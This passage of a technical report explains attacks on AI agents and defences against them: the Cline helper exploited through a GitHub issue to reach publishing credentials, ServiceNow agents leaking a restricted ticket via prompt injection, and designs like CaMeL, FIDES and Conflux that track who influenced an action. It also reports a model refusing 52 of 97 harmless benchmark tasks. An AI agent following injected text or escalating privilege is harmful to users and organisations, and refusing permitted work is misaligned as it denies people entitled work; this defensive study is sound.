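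Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, found that an attacker could use a stolen credential for Cline's nightly versions to publish an update to all users, including those on the regular version. Two of the marketplaces that distribute Cline tie a credential to the publisher, and Cline published its nightly and regular versions under one identity. The third, npm, ties a credential to a package, and Cline used one package for both.

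### From the first report to the unauthorised release

Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February. He received only one reply, which looked automatic and gave a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the helper within 30 minutes. Cline later told him that its response time had been unacceptable.

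By then, someone else had probably found the weakness too. Khan had noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working Cline credentials, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones no longer worked.

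This was incorrect because Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff had checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't display the exposed one. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that people and automated systems had downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times.

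The release contained the normal Cline program plus an instruction to install OpenClaw, the agent software from the display-name cases, without asking. Likhith called OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because, once running, it can give an attacker lasting access to a computer. Cline called the change benign. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said that the installation didn't start OpenClaw's gateway, the part that runs in the background, and that the overall impact was low. Plate's point answers most of Likhith's concern about this release. But the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords, so the low harm was due more to the attacker's choice than to any safeguard.

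Nobody has publicly proved that the attacker got the token through the helper, though Khan considers it the most obvious route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before he announced it, then used the same weakness to steal the credentials. Either way, Cline was right to cancel its credentials, but the release happened because Cline didn't confirm that the old token had stopped working.

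| Case | Who wrote the text | Who read it | Authority used | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow ticket test | A user who could file tickets but not read other people's | Agents working for an administrator | The administrator's | The user could read a restricted ticket |
| Cline, on the likely account | Someone with a GitHub account | The issue helper | The helper's, then the release job's | An unauthorised version reached users |

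### How a requester's limits get lost

Suppose the invented firm adds a second agent that handles payroll questions. The temporary worker asks the office assistant for a summary of staff costs. The assistant requests the figures from the payroll agent, which sends the salary file because the assistant is entitled to request it. The payroll agent could not apply the worker's limits because the assistant's message included the task but not the worker's role. This happened without anyone lying or hiding an instruction.

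*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this as a confused deputy problem between agents, in which the second agent takes the first agent's request as proof that someone has approved the action. According to the report, language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

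They recommend narrowing authority each time one agent passes a task to another. Write L₀ for everything the original requester may do, and Tᵢ for what the task given to agent i requires. The limit on agent i is then:

Lᵢ = Lᵢ₋₁ ∩ Tᵢ

Intersecting sets of permissions can't add any, so no agent in the chain can do more for the requester than the requester could do alone. In the example, L₀ doesn't include reading salaries, so the payroll agent would refuse. If the agent checks only its own permissions, L₀ has no effect on the result.

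Reid and colleagues also want the check repeated before every privileged action, which is complete mediation applied to a chain of agents.

In the ServiceNow test, the requester of record was the administrator, so L₀ would have included both the restricted ticket and the user's ticket. T₁ could have helped instead, since sorting a ticket requires only reading that ticket and setting its category. Reading another person's ticket falls outside the task, no matter who started it. Discovery removed this limit in practice, because an agent with few tools could call one with many.

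Agents can also lose details about the requester when no attacker is involved. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's assistant to book a trip, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent as a plain sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with required fields for the departure airport and cabin class would have forced the booking agent to ask. A field for the requester's role would also help with permissions, but the software would have to fill it in from the login, because a role filled in by a model would be only another in-band claim.

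Cline's case involved no message between agents. The release job was ordinary software that picked up files from a shared cache, and it had no way to detect that the public could have influenced them. Surapani and colleagues suggest that designers ask what authority untrusted content can cause a system to use, and whether anyone can limit and trace that authority. This question also covers Cline's case. A list of the helper's own permissions did not include the most dangerous authority, which belonged to the release job that ran after it.

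### Running with the author's rights

The NCSC's rule is that an agent's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it reads. Following the rule would have stopped the leak in Costello's ticket test, because the user who wrote the text wasn't allowed to see the restricted ticket, so the agents couldn't have opened it either.

ServiceNow has since adopted a narrower rule. In December 2025 it released role masking, which limits an agent to those of the invoking user's roles that also appear on an approved list. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes the result as an intersection, which can be written as:

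R(agent) = R(invoking user) ∩ R(approved)

Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that a restriction on a whole workflow also applies to its agents and their tools, as Reid and colleagues recommend. An approved list with only ticket-handling roles should prevent a sorting agent from making anyone an administrator. But if those roles allowed the agent to read and edit all tickets, it could still copy a restricted one, because the formula doesn't include the roles of the person who wrote the text the agent is reading.

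Customers can also get around the rule by giving an agent its own fixed set of roles, independent of the person using it, because role masking doesn't apply to such an agent. If those roles exceed the user's, the agent resembles Tymshare's compiler with its licence. Administrators can override the requirement to set an approved list, though ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* advises against it. A separate access list controls who may start an agent, but this doesn't address the problem in the ticket test, where the user didn't start anything.

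Adding R(author) to the intersection would close the gap but make the agent somewhat less useful. An agent that sorts tickets may need to set a priority that the author can't change, or compare the ticket with similar ones from other people. If five people have commented on a ticket, the agent would have only the rights that all five share. The software would also have to track whose words influenced each action, even after an agent has summarised or copied them. CaMeL and similar designs try to do this automatically.

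The rule would have suited Cline much better. Anyone can read Cline's open-source code and comment on an issue, and an agent that answers issues needs little more access than that.

### Supervised execution

AppOmni reports that attacks like the one in its ticket test work only when an agent's tools run without human approval. It advises customers to require approval for any tool that changes records or sends email. An administrator who had asked an agent to sort one ticket might well question a request to edit another. AppOmni also warns about a setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does.

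How well approval works as a safeguard depends on who gives it and how carefully. In the demonstration of CVE-2025-12420, the impostor approved the changes. Reid and colleagues describe a slower failure, in which people who face constant requests come to trust the system and approve by reflex. They suggest limiting each reviewer's load and adding known bad actions to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. They would also let low-risk, reversible actions through automatically so that reviewers have time for the rest.

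Cline's developers added the helper so that they wouldn't have to handle every new issue themselves, and requiring approval would have defeated much of that purpose.

### Separating agents and credentials

AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into small teams, each with only the tools for one kind of task. A sorting agent could then enlist only other agents that handle sorting. This limits the damage without requiring anyone to recognise a hostile ticket. It doesn't remove the risk, because a team that legitimately reads and edits tickets can still copy the contents of one into another.

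Khan advised Cline to separate its systems more completely by removing the helper's ability to run commands, no longer using shared caches in release jobs, and publishing test versions as a separate package with its own credentials. The first step would have prevented a hostile issue from taking over the machine. The second would have closed the route Khan found to the publishing credentials, though a takeover could still have exposed the helper's own key for using Claude. With a separate package, a thief who stole the nightly credentials could have reached only people who had chosen to install test versions.

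Cline removed the helper and took caches out of every job that handles publishing credentials. It says any future helper will have read-only access and no ability to run commands. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Each release now has a signed record linking it to a particular version of the code and run of the release job.

Cline had been publishing this way before the attack, but the old token still worked. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* concludes that the attacker used a long-lived token to bypass the safer process. Plate therefore advises developers to disable publishing by token when they adopt signed records, and users to watch for missing records. Monitoring by Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, partly because it had no such record, but the version stayed available for most of the working day.

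Cline's helper did not need to publish anything, so cutting it off from the release job removed no useful function. ServiceNow's agents are harder to isolate because customers want them to read tickets from people with few permissions and act on those tickets with staff permissions.

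## Tracking who influenced an agent's action: CaMeL, FIDES and Conflux

Agents like ServiceNow's are safe only if something reliable tracks whose text influenced each action and checks that record before the action takes place. In three recent designs, CaMeL, FIDES and Conflux, ordinary software outside the language model does this. An attacker may still fool the model, but the model can only propose actions, and the software decides which ones go ahead.

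Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove in *Conflux* that text alone can't determine whether to allow an action. Suppose an agent reads two identical documents, one written by an authorised person and the other by an attacker. A fixed rule that sees only the text must give the same answer for both, so it either obeys the attacker or refuses the authorised person. The rule also needs to know who wrote the document, and a statement of authorship in the text doesn't help because the attacker can copy it.

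### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a Google DeepMind project, in 2025. It develops Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models, one that issues commands and one that processes untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. Suppose a payroll officer at the invented firm asks the assistant to summarise this week's emails from the pension provider and send the summary to the finance manager.

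1. The planner, a language model, receives the officer's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the result to the finance manager.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails as a variable, so the planner never sees what they contain.
3. A separate "quarantined" model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools.
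4. The interpreter keeps labels on every value, recording where it came from and who may read it, and passes them on to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, it compares the labels with the operator's policies.

If one email contains an instruction to send the salary file to an outside address, the quarantined model might write a misleading summary. But the model can't send anything, and the program has no step that opens the salary file. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add steps.

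A fixed plan doesn't protect the values the program uses. If the program looked up the finance manager's address in the emails, a dishonest sender could supply a different one. The policies guard against this, for example by preventing the email tool from sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which researchers can hide hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 freely available models, 13 of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 against the same models without a defence. But when nobody was attacking, the models completed just 24.9% of tasks, down from 59.4%, and used 93.7 thousand tokens per task instead of 28.0 thousand. Many of them couldn't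 write a program that ran, and one failed to do so 68% of the time.

Stronger models lose less. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, protected each agent with CaMeL and set no data policies:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
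| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its completion figures cover only the other 45. On a second benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate by about 5 percentage points and Fable 5's by about 21. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, and some tasks need an extra step that becomes clear only after the agent has read something.

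The undefended GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this that a company with a good enough model doesn't need CaMeL, since attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises designers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything its user can. That is sensible for an agent that changes bank details but would be excessive for one that only recommends restaurants.

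All the attacks that got past CaMeL in this test exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied text from a web page into its message to a second agent, whose planner then treated the whole message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that protecting each agent separately can't rule out such attacks. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. It stopped every attack, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

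### FIDES: labels that restrict what the agent may do next

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Labels on what the agent has read limit which tools it may still use.

Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. When the agent produces z from x and y, the labels combine:

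- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If one of the reports came from a stranger, the summary is also untrusted.

Before each tool call, the software checks two kinds of policy. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the agent had read nothing untrusted when it chose the action. The second allows a message to be sent only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. For tools that send data, an operator can require both conditions or accept either.

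Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in that input. A single email from a stranger would stop the agent from making payments for the rest of the task. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted values as variables and shows the agent only their names. The agent can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The agent can also read the value itself, but its later actions are then restricted.

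An operator may decide that a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model is safe to act on, because it is too short to contain an instruction. The agent could then use that model to check whether any email requests a meeting, and create a meeting if the answer is yes. A stranger could still cause an unwanted meeting, but nothing worse.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

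| Kind of task | No checks | Checks, nothing hidden | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the agent with no checks and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined these and judged that none was real.

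The middle column gives the results when untrusted labels spread freely. Hiding variables recovered some of the lost tasks everywhere except travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). FIDES can be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested CaMeL and FIDES on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer, allowing up to five attempts at each, and reports a total cost of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES. Costa and colleagues had not optimised FIDES for cost, and suggested combining several questions to the quarantined model into one.

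### Conflux: everyone who influenced an action needs permission for it

In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES classed text as either trusted or untrusted. An organisation usually needs finer distinctions, because a payroll officer and a temporary worker are both legitimate staff but have different permissions. Conflux, from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt at Oxford, records the name of everyone whose text reached the agent.

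Write I(e, a) for the set of principals who influenced action a during a run e of the agent, and Pₜ(u, a) for the statement that principal u has permission for a at time t. The action escalates privilege if:

there is some u ∈ I(e, a) for whom Pₜ(u, a) is false

The definition doesn't mention deception or hidden instructions, so the software never has to determine whether a text is an attack. The definition is also broader than Gallo's condition for a confused deputy, which requires that somebody sent a request. But an attacker who already has permission for an action doesn't escalate privilege by getting an agent to perform it, however harmful the result.

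Conflux can't observe influence directly, so it works with a recorded set, C(e, a). It allows the action only if that set is complete, contains at least one name, and satisfies:

Pₜ(u, a) for every u ∈ C(e, a)

The agent therefore has only the permissions that everybody on the list shares. This extends ServiceNow's role masking to include the permissions of whoever wrote the text. Conflux looks up permissions in the organisation's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write separate policies in a new language.

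#### How the record works

Every document has a list of recorded authors. When the agent reads a document, the software adds that document's authors to a list for the run, and anything the agent then writes inherits the whole list. A summary of a stranger's email therefore counts as partly the stranger's work. The software also adds the authors of any value that determines what an action affects, such as an account number. If a source has no known author, the software treats the whole list as unknown and refuses the action.

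A copy's record must list the original's authors. Otherwise, if an administrator pasted a stranger's words into a new document, its record would list only the administrator.

Siu and colleagues asked for a function that identifies which input an agent followed, but doubted that anyone could build a perfect one. Conflux avoids the problem by counting every input that reached the model as an influence, whether or not the model used it. As a drawback, it attributes some actions to people who had nothing to do with them.

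#### Why claiming a role doesn't help

A role claim in a message is text like any other, and its only effect on the record of who influenced an action is to add the message's author. If an outsider signs an email "Head of IT", the software records the account that sent it and looks up what that account may do. The signature may lead the model to write that the request came from an administrator, but that explanation can't remove the sender from the record or count as approval.

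Adding a genuine administrator to the list doesn't help the outsider either. If X and Y are sets of principals and X ⊆ Y, then:

permitted(Y) ⊆ permitted(X)

Conflux allows an action only if everyone on its list may take it, so adding a name can remove permissions but never grant them. This resembles Java's stack inspection, but a name stays on Conflux's list for the rest of the run.

#### Consent

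Conflux treats consent as a separate check that can block an action but can't authorise one. Suppose the firm requires an employee's agreement before anyone changes the employee's medical record. A manager with permission to edit the record still needs that agreement, and the agreement doesn't give editing rights to a manager who lacks them. Likewise, a user who clicks "approve" can't make up for an outsider's missing permission.

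One possible way around this is endorsement, in which somebody vouches for a piece of text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt allow an endorsement to change the text's recorded authors. An organisation would have to strictly control who can endorse text, since the power to change its recorded authors is close to the power to grant permission.

Conflux rechecks permissions immediately before an action, in line with the principle of complete mediation. Each approval covers one exact action under the current policies, so it becomes invalid if someone changes the action's details or an administrator revokes a permission.

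### An administrator, an employee and an outside sender

Suppose the invented firm protects its assistant with Conflux. The IT administrator may file support tickets, book meeting rooms and reset other people's passwords. An employee may file tickets and book rooms. An outside sender may only file a ticket, through the firm's public help page.

| Who influenced the action | File a ticket | Book a room | Reset a colleague's password |
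|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Administrator and employee | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Administrator and outside sender | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| All three | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Administrator and an unknown author | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The administrator asks the assistant to handle the morning's messages. The first is from the employee, who wants a room for Thursday and a new password for a colleague. The assistant books the room, but the software blocks the password reset because the employee couldn't have reset a colleague's password themselves.

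The assistant then opens an email from the outside sender, who claims to be the firm's new IT director and asks for the same reset. The model treats the claim as true and proposes the reset. The software blocks it again because the sender's account lacks that permission.

The administrator now asks the assistant to book the team a room for Friday too. The request is harmless and has nothing to do with the email, but the software refuses it because the outside sender is on the list.

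Buckley and Schroeder de Witt address this problem with exposure planning, in which the agent orders its reading and actions to avoid needless refusals. It could book all the rooms before opening outside mail, or read that mail in an isolated run whose results stay out of the main one. Planning can't help when an action depends on text from someone without permission for that action. If the administrator decides that the employee's reset request is genuine, the administrator can perform the reset personally or ask for it in a new run in which the agent hasn't read the note.

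In Costello's tests on ServiceNow, this rule would have prevented an agent from giving a ticket's author the administrator role. It is less clear whether it would have prevented the leak of the restricted ticket, because the agents copied that ticket into another one, whose author may have been allowed to edit it. Stopping the leak depends on Conflux's separate checks on who may read what, which Conflux's main proof doesn't cover.

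### What Buckley and Schroeder de Witt proved and tested

They proved that Conflux's central rule allows no action that escalates privilege if five conditions hold:

- Every action with outside effects goes through the check.
- The record names everyone who influenced the action.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The action carried out is the one the software approved, under permissions that are still current.
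- The list of names is complete and not empty.

Conflux has no published results for live attacks, completed tasks or overhead that can be compared with those for CaMeL and FIDES. Its AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so the agent attempted no actions for Conflux to block. The paper also applies three ways of recording authors to 351 simulated cases of delegation, without using a language model. In 208 cases the task was safe, and in 48 a careless rule would allow an escalation.

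| Whom the record names | Average number of names | Safe tasks allowed | Escalations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who could have written the text | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Authenticated contributors | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Checking only the requester, as the ServiceNow agents did, missed every escalation. Counting everyone who could have edited a document as an influence was safe but blocked 35 legitimate tasks. An organisation that knows who actually wrote what would avoid both problems, at least in these simplified cases. A real agent would probably complete fewer tasks, because it may react badly to a refusal or read things it doesn't need.

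### Lost tasks

The most common objection to all these designs is that restrictions accumulate until the agent can do very little. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with FIDES, argues that the usual comparison is unfair. It compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, would have to ask a person before doing anything important.

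They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could complete without any human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asks before every action with consequences completed 24.3%, FIDES completed 50.1%, and their new planner, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia runs on top of FIDES and tells the agent about the labels and policies, so that the agent can look for a way to do the task without breaking the policies.

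This is a good reply for a bank that already requires approval for every payment. It will not persuade a company that lets its agents act freely, because that company would notice only the lost tasks.

Costa and colleagues also regard many of the failures as correct. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. But by their classification, over 40% of the banking and messaging tasks require the agent to decide what to do from the data it finds. A lot of ordinary office work involves doing what other people's emails ask. Conflux allows more of this work, since an agent can act on a colleague's email if the colleague has the necessary permission.

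AgentDojo may also underestimate how much defences reduce task completion. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks require agents to adjust more as they work, found that GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each defence it tested than with none, although most of the defences had done well on AgentDojo.

### Who writes the policies

CaMeL and FIDES need somebody to label data and decide what each tool may do with it. Costa and colleagues assume that the labels exist or that software can infer them, for instance by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. In their tests, they marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a real operator doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would let an attack through.

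Having the agent's own model write the policies doesn't solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that works this way, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Their alternative, CapLite, derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. It allows a change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other detail that determines what the change affects. No attack succeeded against CapLite, which used 17.1 thousand tokens per task, less than a fifth of CaMeL's total. It completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL on the same models. The rule is strict enough that an agent asked to "pay the attached invoice" would have to check the amount with the user, because the request doesn't include it.

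Conflux relies on existing permissions, which saves work but carries over any mistakes in them. If the firm has given every employee access to payroll, Conflux will let any employee's email influence a payroll change. Even when the permissions are right, someone who is allowed to pay suppliers could still influence the agent to pay the wrong amount. Conflux can check individual details of an action, but only those a developer has marked as important.

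### Approval by reflex

When a policy blocks an action, CaMeL-style and FIDES-style agents can ask the user to approve it. Reid and colleagues had warned that people who face constant requests start approving them automatically. Kolluri and colleagues accept this, and argue that tracking data reduces the number of requests. Across the tasks completed with o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed 48.2 approvals in total on average, and FIDES needed 18.8. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

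Prudentia avoids some of these requests by asking the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve them all at once instead of one by one. But a user who vouches for the email without reading it carefully also authorises any jobs that an attacker added. The researchers assume in their figures that people approve only what they should. They leave the design of clearer approval screens, which might show where the data came from, to future work.

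Under Conflux's rule, a user's approval can't replace a missing permission. This limits the damage from careless approval, but it also means a user who has read the request carefully, and is right to approve it, can't override the refusal.

### Whether the record can be trusted

All three designs rely on a record of where text came from instead of trusting the model, and each record has gaps. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL's interpreter. A program might set a ticket's priority to "normal" and change it to "urgent" only if a stranger's email asks for that. If the email doesn't ask, the priority keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined the outcome. Rajani and colleagues' full tracking would catch this kind of influence through decisions. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL has the same flaw and say the interpreter needs strengthening.

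FIDES deliberately leaves some indirect influence untracked. It guarantees confidentiality only for data that the agent passes on directly, so an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses and in what order. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this leak too would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say the most contestable of their assumptions is that the records are accurate. In their example, an attacker who controls a mail gateway delivers a harmless message from a trusted person but withholds a second message correcting it. This changes what the agent does, but the record names only the trusted person because the attacker wrote nothing. Misidentifying a sender would be just as damaging. If Conflux had protected Ash but relied on Discord display names, it would have recorded the impostor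 as Ash's owner and allowed the impostor to do everything the owner could.

These problems are still preferable to relying on a model to infer who is speaking, because engineers can inspect the interpreter, correct the faulty step and test it again, as OpenClaw's developers did with their permission lists. A fairly accurate record is achievable inside one company, where people log in before they write. An email from another company is harder to attribute, because the recipient's software has to rely on credentials that someone else issued.

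## Carrying proof of delegated authority between agents and services

The easiest way to let an agent pay an invoice is to give it a user's bank password. The bank then sees an ordinary login and can't tell whether the user or the agent sent the payment, or what the user had asked for. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, reports that sharing passwords with agents has become common at home and at work. Designs such as CaMeL and Conflux track who influenced an action inside one system, but a bank can't inspect another company's records, so it needs evidence that arrives with the request.

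An agent can prove its delegated authority with a token signed by the issuer. The token identifies the user and the agent, and specifies what the agent may do, which service may accept the token and when it expires.

### One invoice, from the user to the bank

Suppose Nadia pays suppliers at the invented firm and may pay any approved supplier up to £10,000 per invoice. At 9:00 she asks the office assistant to pay invoice 4471 from Holt, a paper supplier. The assistant passes payments to a separate payment agent, which deals with the bank.

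1. Nadia logs in to the firm's authorization server, the software that issues its tokens, and approves the task. The server issues the assistant a token, which the assistant uses to look up the invoice. The amount is £1,840.
2. The assistant exchanges its token for a narrower one that names the payment agent.
3. The payment agent presents that token to the bank's authorization server, which has an agreement with the firm. The bank's server issues a third token for this payment alone.

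| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Nadia | Nadia | Nadia |
| Agent | Office assistant | Payment agent, acting for the assistant | Payment agent |
| Permitted action | Read Holt's invoices and pay them, up to £2,000 | Pay invoice 4471, up to £1,840 | Pay £1,840 to Holt's registered account, once |
| Intended recipient | The firm's own systems | The bank's authorization server | The bank's payment service |
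| Expires | 10:00 | 9:15 | 9:07 |

Write P₀ for the set of payments that Nadia may make, and Pᵢ for the set that token i allows. At every step the set stays the same or gets smaller:

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

This is the narrowing rule that Reid and colleagues recommend for chains of agents, with a signature at each step so that an outside party can check it. If the payment agent requested a £18,400 token from the bank's server, the server would refuse because the second token allows only £1,840.

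Before paying, the bank checks the third token's signature, recipient and expiry, and compares the payment with the action the token permits. It should also check that the sender is the payment agent and not someone who copied the token. The token can include a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. The bank also has to record which tokens it has accepted, so that a token permitting one payment can't be used for a second.

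Narrowing restricts each token but does not cap the total across tokens. If Nadia allows the assistant to spend £5,000 in a day, and it gives two payment agents a token for up to £5,000 each, both tokens are within her limit but the agents can spend £10,000 between them. To enforce her limit, someone has to keep a running total of what both agents spend. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

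### OAuth and the drafts that extend it

Most of these steps use OAuth, the family of standards behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is there to consent and that authority passes only once, from one client to one service. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to either let the agent reuse the user's token, which makes the agent and the user indistinguishable, or give the agent a broad permanent key.

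Token exchange, an OAuth extension standardized in 2020 as RFC 8693, fixes part of this. The new token has one field for the user, called "sub", and another for whoever is acting on the user's behalf, called "act". The "act" field can also list earlier agents in the chain, but the standard treats those as information only. The bank could record that the office assistant was involved, but would base its decision on Nadia and the payment agent. Under the standard, a server can narrow permissions at each exchange but doesn't have to.

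*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the user sign the delegation. The design has three tokens: an ordinary ID token for the user, an ID token for the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and states the limits. The bank could then check Nadia's signature instead of trusting that an authorization server had obtained her consent, as it must with token exchange, but Nadia would have a signing key to protect.

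The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on guidance for agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), from companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that existing standards cover most of what is needed. In their proposal, each agent gets a unique identifier and short-lived credentials tied to it. They reject permanent API keys, which don't identify the holder and are hard to replace. They also say the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, so that nobody can trick it into revealing them.

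An IETF working group has adopted this draft and continues it under a new name, according to the IETF's record. Other drafts come from individuals, and no working group has adopted them. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone updates it. Among the individual drafts, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines OAuth extensions to carry evidence of the user's consent across several agents, and Kumar (2026) uses token exchange to narrow permissions at each step.

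### The Model Context Protocol's ban on passing tokens through

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is widely used to connect agents to tools. A program that offers tools is called an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the 28 July edition, makes authorization optional. Remote servers that support it should follow rules based on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. Servers on the user's own computer instead take credentials from their environment, which gives them something close to ambient authority.

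Under the rules for remote servers, an agent must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens not meant for it. A server that needs to call another service must get a separate token for that service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the agent.

Suppose the firm's payment tool were an MCP server that forwarded the assistant's token to the bank. The tool and the bank might each rely on the other to check the token, so that neither did. The bank's records could also attribute the payment to the wrong program, and someone with a stolen token could reach the bank through the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives these reasons for the ban on forwarding tokens this way and says the practice could create a confused deputy.

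Some MCP servers connect many client programs to an outside service under one shared identity. If the service remembers that a user approved that identity, a hostile client can use an approval the user gave to a different client. To prevent this, the same guidance requires MCP servers to ask for and record consent separately for each client.

Even with a ban on forwarded tokens, the payment tool may get a bank token that names only the tool. The bank then doesn't receive the name of the person who made the request, just as the invented firm's payroll tool doesn't. Token exchange can keep Nadia's name in the new token, but according to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), MCP has no rule for recording a chain of agents or for narrowing permissions along it.

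MCP also lets an agent gain permissions during a task. When a server refuses a request because the token lacks a permission, the agent can request a new token that includes it from the authorization server. The specification recommends requesting all the earlier permissions again at the same time, so that the agent doesn't lose them. This is convenient for long tasks, but the agent may end up holding every permission it has needed since the task began. Starting a new token for each part of the task would better follow the principle of least privilege.

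Deployed servers fall far short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools with no authentication. The survey's researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Signed payment mandates and NIST's project

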